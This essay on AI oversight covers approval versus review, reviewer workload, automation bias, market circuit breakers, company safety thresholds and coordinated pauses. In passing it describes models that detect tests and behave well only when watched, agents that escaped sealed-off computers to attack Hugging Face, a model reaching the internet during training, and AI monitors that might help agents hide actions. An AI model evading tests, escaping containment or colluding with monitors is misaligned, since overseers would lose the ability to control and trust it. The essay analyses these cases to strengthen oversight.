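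These forms of oversight differ most when the person is slow or distracted. If a doctor must approve each drug dose an AI system proposes, a busy doctor delays treatment, but no patient gets an unchecked dose. A self-driving car, by contrast, keeps going unless the supervising driver brakes. A bank that audits its automated loan decisions once a month can compensate people it wrongly refused, but a later audit could not undo a fatal dose. Approval therefore suits rare, irreversible actions, while later review is better for common ones that can be corrected.

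The EU's AI Act leaves much of this choice open. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text, which requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it malfunctions
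- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware that they may trust it too much
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The Act does not require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, so a company could provide everything on the list and still have overseers who miss most errors.

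### How many reviewers approval would take

Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Suppose each agent took one action an hour that needed approval, and each approval took two minutes. Both of those figures are assumptions. If *N* agents each make *r* requests an hour and a request takes *m* minutes, then

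reviewers needed at any moment = *N* × *r* × *m* / 60

That gives 30,000 × 1 × 2 / 60 = 1,000 people working without a break. Because agents run day and night, the company would need about 4,200 people on 40-hour weeks.

One action an hour is a low estimate if every action needs approval. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour. Reviewing all of them without slowing the agents would take about 45,000 reviewers working at once, roughly eight times Anthropic's staff. If each agent instead waited for its answer, 18,000 reviewers would be enough, but the agents would get only 40% as much done.

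Most of these decisions, such as opening a file or running a test, are probably harmless. A company could use software to pick out the risky ones and send only those to a person.

| Share of actions needing approval | Reviewers at once, 1 action an hour | Reviewers at once, 45 actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 45,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 4,500 |
| 1% | 10 | 450 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 45 |

Requiring human approval for one action in a thousand is clearly feasible, but reviewers then see only the actions that software selects. Suppose 1,000 of a billion actions are dangerous, and the software flags 95% of those along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would never see 50 of the dangerous actions, however carefully they worked. They would also get about a million false alarms, so only about one request in 1,050 would be dangerous. After approving hundreds of harmless requests in a row,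 few reviewers would read the next one closely.

Anthropic already relies mostly on software to oversee its agents. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. At half an hour each, that is 25 hours of human work a week for a platform with 30,000 agents.

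This may be a sensible use of people's time, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions the software missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for whether oversight is keeping pace with automated AI research. One useful figure would be the share of dangerous actions that a monitor misses when testers plant them.

### What happened to review when output doubled

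Software companies have long used a form of approval in which a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI affected this practice at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year.

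The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their main estimate of AI's contribution is a 1.46-times increase. In total, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
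|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The company set a target for output but none for review, and began approving some changes automatically when its reviewers could not keep up. A third of the changes ended up going in without any human review, though nobody had decided this at the start.

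The code did not obviously get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company had also embraced AI more eagerly than most, so its experience may not be typical.

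The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public AI-related code repositories. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. People who ran fleets of agents got reviews for less than 30% of their pull requests. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so these contributors were already atypical. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review.

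### Approving too readily

A person who does check an AI system's output may still accept a wrong answer. Psychologists call this overreliance on a machine's advice automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with students in a flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, those students noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they took that action about 65% of the time, although their instruments showed it was wrong.

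Wrong suggestions also mislead experts. In a study that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

The researchers planted those errors, so the figures do not show how often doctors go wrong in practice. A review of clinical studies by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) found a smaller effect, with wrong advice raising the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A system that is usually right can still improve results overall. But someone whose job is to catch its rare errors has to judge well when the system is wrong, which is when these studies found that people performed worst.

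Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. This may weaken Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which relies partly on overseers being aware of the bias and, for remote biometric identification, on a second person checking the result. The second check would be more useful if that person had to identify the face without seeing the machine's answer.

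Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies could do harm by making flawed systems seem legitimate. An agency can defend a dubious tool for predicting crime by saying an officer makes the final decision, then blame the officer when the tool is wrong. Green wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review that case before the agency was allowed to use the tool.

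Green's argument is strong where human approval is the main reason for allowing an otherwise unacceptable system. It does not imply that removing the person would improve the system. Companies could address much of his objection by testing their overseers with planted errors, as airport security staff test baggage screeners with fake weapons.

### When a human pause mattered

On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter jets and the president's emergency command plane took off, without the president. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, found nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

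The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that he was right were only about even.

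Leaders in both countries would still have had to order a launch, so nobody can say how close either alarm came to causing a war. But a machine programmed to retaliate on the satellite warning alone would have launched in 1983. The officers could do better because they had another source of evidence and some knowledge of how wars begin. They also had a few minutes to decide, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries and no weapon would launch unless somebody ordered it.

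An employee approving an AI agent's request every two minutes has few of these advantages. The employee usually sees only the agent's own account of the proposed action, and a hundred more requests are waiting. The nuclear cases therefore offer little support for routine approval, but they do support human approval of a few very serious actions, provided the approvers have independent evidence and enough time to use it.

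### Should people keep the final say for good?

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks people should remain in control however capable AI becomes. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposes systems that far surpass people at particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease, but always stay within limits people set. He wants to avoid open-ended autonomy because nobody knows how to control a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers.

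Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, makes a political case for the same conclusion. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that governments have always depended on the cooperation of many people. A government might replace soldiers with machines and workers' taxes with revenue from data centres. People could then lose their influence even if elections continued. Ball believes no amount of scientific progress or economic growth is worth that loss.

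In an October lecture at Harvard, Ball attacked what he called the "silent consensus" in the AI industry, the belief that machines will inevitably take over running society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he argued its adherents had overestimated the speed of the change. Five or ten years ago, he said, they would have expected today's AI to cause much more unemployment than it has. He admitted that he could be wrong and that liberal principles might have to give way if AI-run companies began to beat human competitors.

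Employment is a poor measure of control, however. At the company He and colleagues studied, people kept their jobs but looked at a smaller share of the work. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture, Ball himself imagines a company whose AI does almost everything better than people can. If human involvement only slows the business down, its managers and owners have "a powerful incentive to take their hands off the wheel". In the earlier example, agents that waited for approval got 40% as much done. A company that accepted this loss would struggle to compete with one that did not.

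Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, for example, and people pass on a culture only if it offers them something. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to respond to human needs. The effects would reinforce each other, since companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws in ways that made it easier to replace more workers. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and each step might look reasonable to the person taking it.

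Kulveit and colleagues think people might be unable to vote to stop the loss of human oversight, even if they noticed it and had advice from loyal AI systems, because the institutions through which they would object are also becoming less dependent on people. How far this process would go is speculative, but the argument is a good reason to doubt that human oversight will last just because everyone says they want it. A law requiring every competitor to keep the same human step would remove much of the pressure to drop it within one country, though rivals abroad could ignore the law.

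Permanent human control also raises the question of which humans would have it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile opinion piece, argues that Ball's approach could leave a government-backed monopoly in charge of AI. Ball says concentrated power is the danger he most wants to avoid, but he has not yet explained in detail how to keep a few people from controlling AI.

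### Loosening oversight as trust grows

On a more flexible view, close supervision is temporary. Employers check a new surgeon's work more closely than an experienced one's, and they could treat AI the same way. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes roughly this position. Anthropic expects to give AI more autonomy as evidence about its values and behaviour improves, but regards giving AI irrevocable power as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution.

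If a system makes *n* independent decisions without a serious error, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 faultless decisions, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, 30,000 agents that each take one important action an hour would make 30 serious errors an hour. To show that such errors happen less than once a month, the company would need about 67 million faultless actions, or three months of work by the whole fleet, and somebody would have to check them all. With AI capability doubling every four months, the company would probably replace the model soon afterwards, and it would not yet have the same evidence for the new one.

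The calculation also depends on the system behaving the same way whether or not people are checking. A surgeon with a good record has little reason to change once the supervisor leaves. A model that can recognise tests might behave well only until its owners loosen oversight, so its clean record is weaker evidence than a surgeon's. Companies can still reasonably loosen oversight where errors are easy to reverse, because they will find out if they were wrong. They should be slowest to loosen it for actions such as changing the monitoring software, since an error there could keep them from detecting all the others.

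### Control over actions and control over limits

Much of the disagreement about keeping people in charge comes from confusing control over each action with control over goals and limits. Approving every action takes more people as machines act faster, but the work of setting limits doesn't grow with the number of actions. A company might have 200 rules about what its agents may spend, which networks they may reach and what they may never do. Reviewing each rule for two working days every quarter would take about seven people, whether the company ran 30,000 agents or 30 million.

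People can therefore still set limits on a system that acts much faster than they do, but they can approve only a small number of serious actions themselves. Stock exchange officials, for example, already set the price falls at which trading halts automatically. Fast systems can also meet Ball's principle that a high-stakes AI action should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, because the tracing can happen afterwards.

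This kind of limit is useful only if the system cannot get around it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be on sealed-off computers. Limits on single agents can also fail to control what many agents do together. If each of 30,000 agents may spend $100 without asking, together they may spend $3 million. The company therefore also needs limits on totals, and people who check whether the results are what they intended.

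People with the power to change the limits must also be able to use it. If a hospital's staff have forgotten how to treat patients without its AI system, its managers may have the legal right to switch the system off but not dare to. Hospitals already practise working through computer failures, and regular drills without AI would help keep switching it off a practical option.

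## Deciding in advance: triggers, automatic brakes and emergency powers

When a company sets spending limits for its AI agents, people make the decision before the agents act. Governments and companies can handle larger dangers the same way. They can debate at length what to do if a measurable condition, called a trigger, is met, and then act without a new debate if it is. The first debate can take two years, provided it ends before the danger arrives, because only the steps after the trigger is met count towards the response time.

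### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a government fears that AI will soon be able to shut down power grids. Officials choose what to measure, such as the share of realistic test networks that a model breaks into without help. They set a level, perhaps half the networks, that would trigger a response, such as stopping all training of that model within a day. Someone has to confirm the result, perhaps an outside laboratory that repeats the test. Officials also have to decide what would end the stop. Otherwise, the company might restart the next morning, or a temporary stop might turn into a ban that no legislature voted for.

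Requiring a second test before stopping work reduces false alarms, but it misses more dangerous models and delays the response. Suppose companies test 20 harmless models a year and the test wrongly flags 5% of them, causing one false alarm a year. If a model must also fail a second, independent test with the same error rate, false alarms fall to one every 20 years. But if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, requiring a model to fail both catches only 81%, so nearly twice as many get through. If the second test takes a month, the danger also lasts a month longer. A sensible compromise is to stop work briefly after the first failure and use the second test to decide whether to extend the stop.

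### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic triggers for decades. In 2010, one helped to stop a crash that was too fast for any committee to respond. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

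High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, find that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

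At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, under a rule meant to keep one price fall from setting off another. Nobody had to approve the stop. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. Over the next 23 minutes the price rose 6.4%, even though the fund's program kept selling for the first few.

The five-second pause was enough because the fall had little to do with the value of the companies in the index. A committee advising the two agencies thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

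The pause did not protect individual shares. As prices plunged, many trading firms' own automatic pauses went off, and some firms then left the market altogether. So few buyers remained that some shares sold for a penny, while others sold for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where they had been minutes earlier. The existing market-wide brakes did not go off because they required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which had fallen by a little over 9%.

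The two agencies published a preliminary report after 12 days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a new brake for single shares (SEC, 2010). If the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. In September the SEC extended the rule to shares in the larger Russell 1000 index. The full report came out on 1 October, almost five months after the crash.

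So the SEC acted well before it finished working out what had happened. That was reasonable, because a mistaken five-minute stop does little harm and the first version of the rule was due to lapse in December. The SEC already had authority over the exchanges' rules, so nobody had to wait for Congress.

### What a market has that AI lacks

A market can reopen and an exchange can cancel trades that made no sense, but nobody can undo the harm from a power cut at a hospital or recall a model's weights once people have copied them. A brake on AI therefore has to act before the harm, on weaker evidence, so it will cause more false alarms than a market's does.

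An exchange also measures a price, which everyone can see and changes by the second, whereas evaluators may need weeks to test a model and may still disagree about the result. All trading in a contract takes place on the exchange's own computers, but no single body controls every frontier model.

The trading of individual shares offers a closer parallel to AI. Each firm was prudent to stop trading, but when many did so separately, the market ran out of buyers. The SEC therefore made all the exchanges halt a share together. The harm is different when one AI company pauses alone, because its customers can go to a less careful competitor, but a common trigger would help here too.

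A badly designed brake can speed up what it should prevent. In January 2016 China began halting share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. As prices approached a limit, investors rushed to sell while they still could. Both halts took effect on the first day of trading and again three days later, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. AI companies that expected a training ban might likewise hurry to finish their largest runs.

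### Company thresholds under pressure

Anthropic published the first detailed set of AI triggers in September 2023. The company defined levels of dangerous capability, matched each with safety measures, and promised to pause if a model reached a level before the measures were ready. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone build a weapon that could cause mass casualties. It was right to act before it had proof, because waiting for proof means running the risk in the meantime.

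In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has said the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so that lead may seldom exist. Anthropic still paused some of its work later that year, but without the promise, pauses were harder for outsiders to predict or demand.

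OpenAI had reserved a similar right when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in that revision.

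OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 revision, says that threshold sounds extremely high, but a model reached it within 17 months.

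OpenAI took some time to decide that its models had met its definition of Critical. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July 2026. Twelve days later Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that several experts thought the models involved already met the definition. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not answer her questions about whether these models qualified. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought they did, but he conceded that the wording was open to dispute. A Critical model must find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack might not have been serious enough.

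On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for another model, Astra. It confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, 50 days after the attack had ended. Astra was the first model to receive the label, so the July models never did.

The threshold did change OpenAI's behaviour. From 7 August the company monitored all use of Astra with tools, and much of the work on Astra stayed paused until it met stricter security rules. At launch, OpenAI restricted access to the model's strongest hacking functions and warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

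But some Astra training had continued throughout August, and OpenAI began the release two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. So the highest danger level in OpenAI's rules led to partial pauses, a delay and a restricted product. The rules allow this if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI both wrote the rules and judged the safeguards.

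### Tests that models recognise and rules that companies rewrite

A trigger based on tests is weaker if models can detect the tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 5% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. Now suppose dangerous models detect the test half the time and behave well when they do. The test then flags only 45% of them, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 6%.

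Even then, a model that fails a test is as likely to be dangerous as not, so a failure should set off the trigger, but a pass should not be taken as permission. Incidents during ordinary use should also count, because people learned more about what the models would do from the Hugging Face attack than they could have from a hacking score.

Ambiguous wording causes disputes even when everyone accepts the evidence. In February 2026, according to Nolan, critics said that OpenAI's High rating for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, obliged it to add safeguards against the model working against its developers. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were required only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could. Both sides could have settled the question by agreeing in advance how many hours counted as a long period.

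Companies also revise their thresholds as models approach them, as OpenAI was doing in August. Some revision is necessary. OpenAI's old framework paid too little attention to what models might do during training and testing, a gap the Hugging Face attack had exposed. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it now controls a model from training to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company requires a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and admits that this slows releases.

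If a company can loosen a safety threshold just before reaching it, the company has promised only to reconsider at that point, not to act. One remedy would be to let companies tighten a threshold immediately but make them wait six months and get outside approval before loosening it. The looser threshold would never apply to a model already in training. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act has required frontier companies to have a safety policy of this kind since August 2025, so regulators there could attach conditions to how companies change it.

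### Pausing together

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a trigger that several companies would share. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and any developer whose model failed would stop training and releasing it. Other developers would hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. The companies would then investigate, add precautions, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

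During the pause, participants would also suspend publication of related research and, where possible, access to similar models already on sale. They would therefore have to keep the weights of their frontier models private. They would also need to plan for interruptions by finding other uses for idle chips and not promising release dates.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Public pressure alone might persuade companies to pause, or the companies could sign an agreement to do so. They could instead hire the same auditor, who would tell the others when one company's model failed. The strictest version would legally require testing and pausing. A shared auditor or a statute could reduce the antitrust risk of an agreement among competitors.

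In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But their proposal does not specify how dangerous the capabilities must be or define a "similar" model, and companies would fight over those details. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three years later, no agreement required anyone else to stop.

OpenAI came closer to the idea on 30 November 2026, when it proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with proof that they could monitor the model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models, alongside other tests.

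Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* points, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Engineers can calculate it throughout training, before the model can act on anything, so it is attractive as an early alarm. Companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same secret text and the same units. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity might show that a model is generally more capable but could fail to detect the particular skill that makes it dangerous.

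| | Single-share halt, 2010 | OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Coordinated pausing, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share price | Tests and expert judgement | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Level | 10% move in five minutes | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help | Left open |
| Response | Trading stops on all US exchanges | Development halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards | All participants stop work on similar models |
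| Who confirms | Nobody | OpenAI, with advice from an internal group | A developer or an auditor |
| Ending | After five minutes | When OpenAI judges the safeguards adequate | When developers meet agreed safety thresholds |

### A brake for running agents

Capability thresholds work over weeks. For agents that are already running, OpenAI has built a brake more like the exchange's. It announced the system on 9 November, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. IT之家 reports that the system, called Control Room, can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the models, so it does not rely on each research team to build its own off switch.

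Deciding to use the brake takes much longer. When a model reached the internet on 20 September, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's rule allows staff 30 minutes to check the most serious alerts, so detection, review and the stop itself could take about 46 minutes, compared with about 36 minutes for the flash crash, including the recovery.

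OpenAI's rule has the right default, because the work stops if staff are still unsure. An automatic stop during the review would be better for the most serious alerts. It would cut the delay after an alert from half an hour to 35 seconds, and a false alarm would stop work only for the time needed to check it.

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies write contingency plans for events such as a training run that produces a model more capable than expected, or a model caught seeking unmonitored access to its own data centre. Companies would also name the person who must respond and give that person the power to withdraw the model.

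### Powers granted in advance

No list of triggers will cover every danger. A legislature can prepare for surprises by giving an agency the power to act within set limits, as Congress did with the SEC. Legislators debate the limits once, and the agency can then act within days.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's model for AI regulation, can ground unsafe aircraft but doesn't always do so promptly. It could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the aircraft's first fatal crash. In December 2018 it estimated that the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. But no rule tied such an estimate to a grounding, and airlines kept flying the plane. The FAA grounded it in March 2019, three days after a second fatal crash, which came less than five months after the first. Even an agency with broad powers benefits from a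 trigger, because its officials can hesitate to use those powers.

The FAA had also let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. An AI agency would be tempted to do something similar, since companies employ most of the experts. Amodei suggests instead that private organisations test models under government licence and inspection. They could hire specialists and change their tests faster than a government department.

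SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have put a version of this into law. Under an early version of the bill, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. The attorney general could revoke a body's licence if technology made its methods obsolete or if a model it had certified caused serious harm. The first ground is useful in a fast-moving field because it would let officials act before a disaster.

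Assessors might compete for business by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Legal protection for certified developers would make a lax certificate even more valuable. Government could assign assessors to companies instead of letting companies choose, and could pay them from a common levy. Licensed assessors would also do little to speed up oversight unless a bad result gave someone the authority to stop the model.

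An emergency power to stop training needs stronger protection against abuse, since a government could use it to punish a company that had criticised it. In addition to the limits Amodei proposes, the company should be able to challenge the order in court. To avoid delay, the order could take effect before the review, with a judge hearing the company soon afterwards, perhaps within two weeks. An order that lapsed after 30 days would set a wrongly accused company back by about a quarter of a four-month doubling time.

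An expiry date does little if the official who declared the emergency can keep renewing it. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a better rule, under which the legislature must approve each extension by a larger majority than the last, rising from a simple majority to 80%. For AI, this rule would let a government act on thin evidence for a month or two but require broad agreement to continue. A small minority could then end an emergency halt that was still needed, so the government would have to pass an ordinary law in the meantime.

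### AI that helps the overseers

Institutions could also use AI to respond faster. It can search incident reports for patterns, compare a company's safety claims with its records, and draft rules and guidance. Suppose AI speeds up ten months of a 24-month process tenfold. The process then takes 15 months, which is still long, because voting, hearing objections and preparing to comply take as much time as before. By the warning formula, at a doubling time of four months, an alarm could come later, at about 7% of the dangerous level instead of 1.6%.

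Amodei wants drug regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments, so that they could adopt the simulations as soon as these proved reliable. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Otherwise a small company might have two weeks to answer a case prepared with much better AI than it can use.

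The most serious objection is that overseers would come to depend on what they oversee. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. In its August post on pacing, it argues that this will let safeguards keep up with capability. It is probably right that people alone could not review everything its agents do. But a monitor built from the same model as the agents may share their blind spots, or might even help them hide something.

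Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. But if the monitors learned from the same data and 5% of dangerous actions fool both for that reason, about 5.3% get through, even if their other errors are independent. A third monitor of the same kind would hardly help, just as adding members does little for a committee whose only evidence is one misleading report.

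A regulator could reduce this dependence by using models from different companies, including older ones that are less able to deceive, and by planting dangerous actions to see which monitors catch them. It should also run its tools on its own computers. If it rented computers from a frontier company, an order to shut down that company's model might also disable the tools needed to check that the company had complied.
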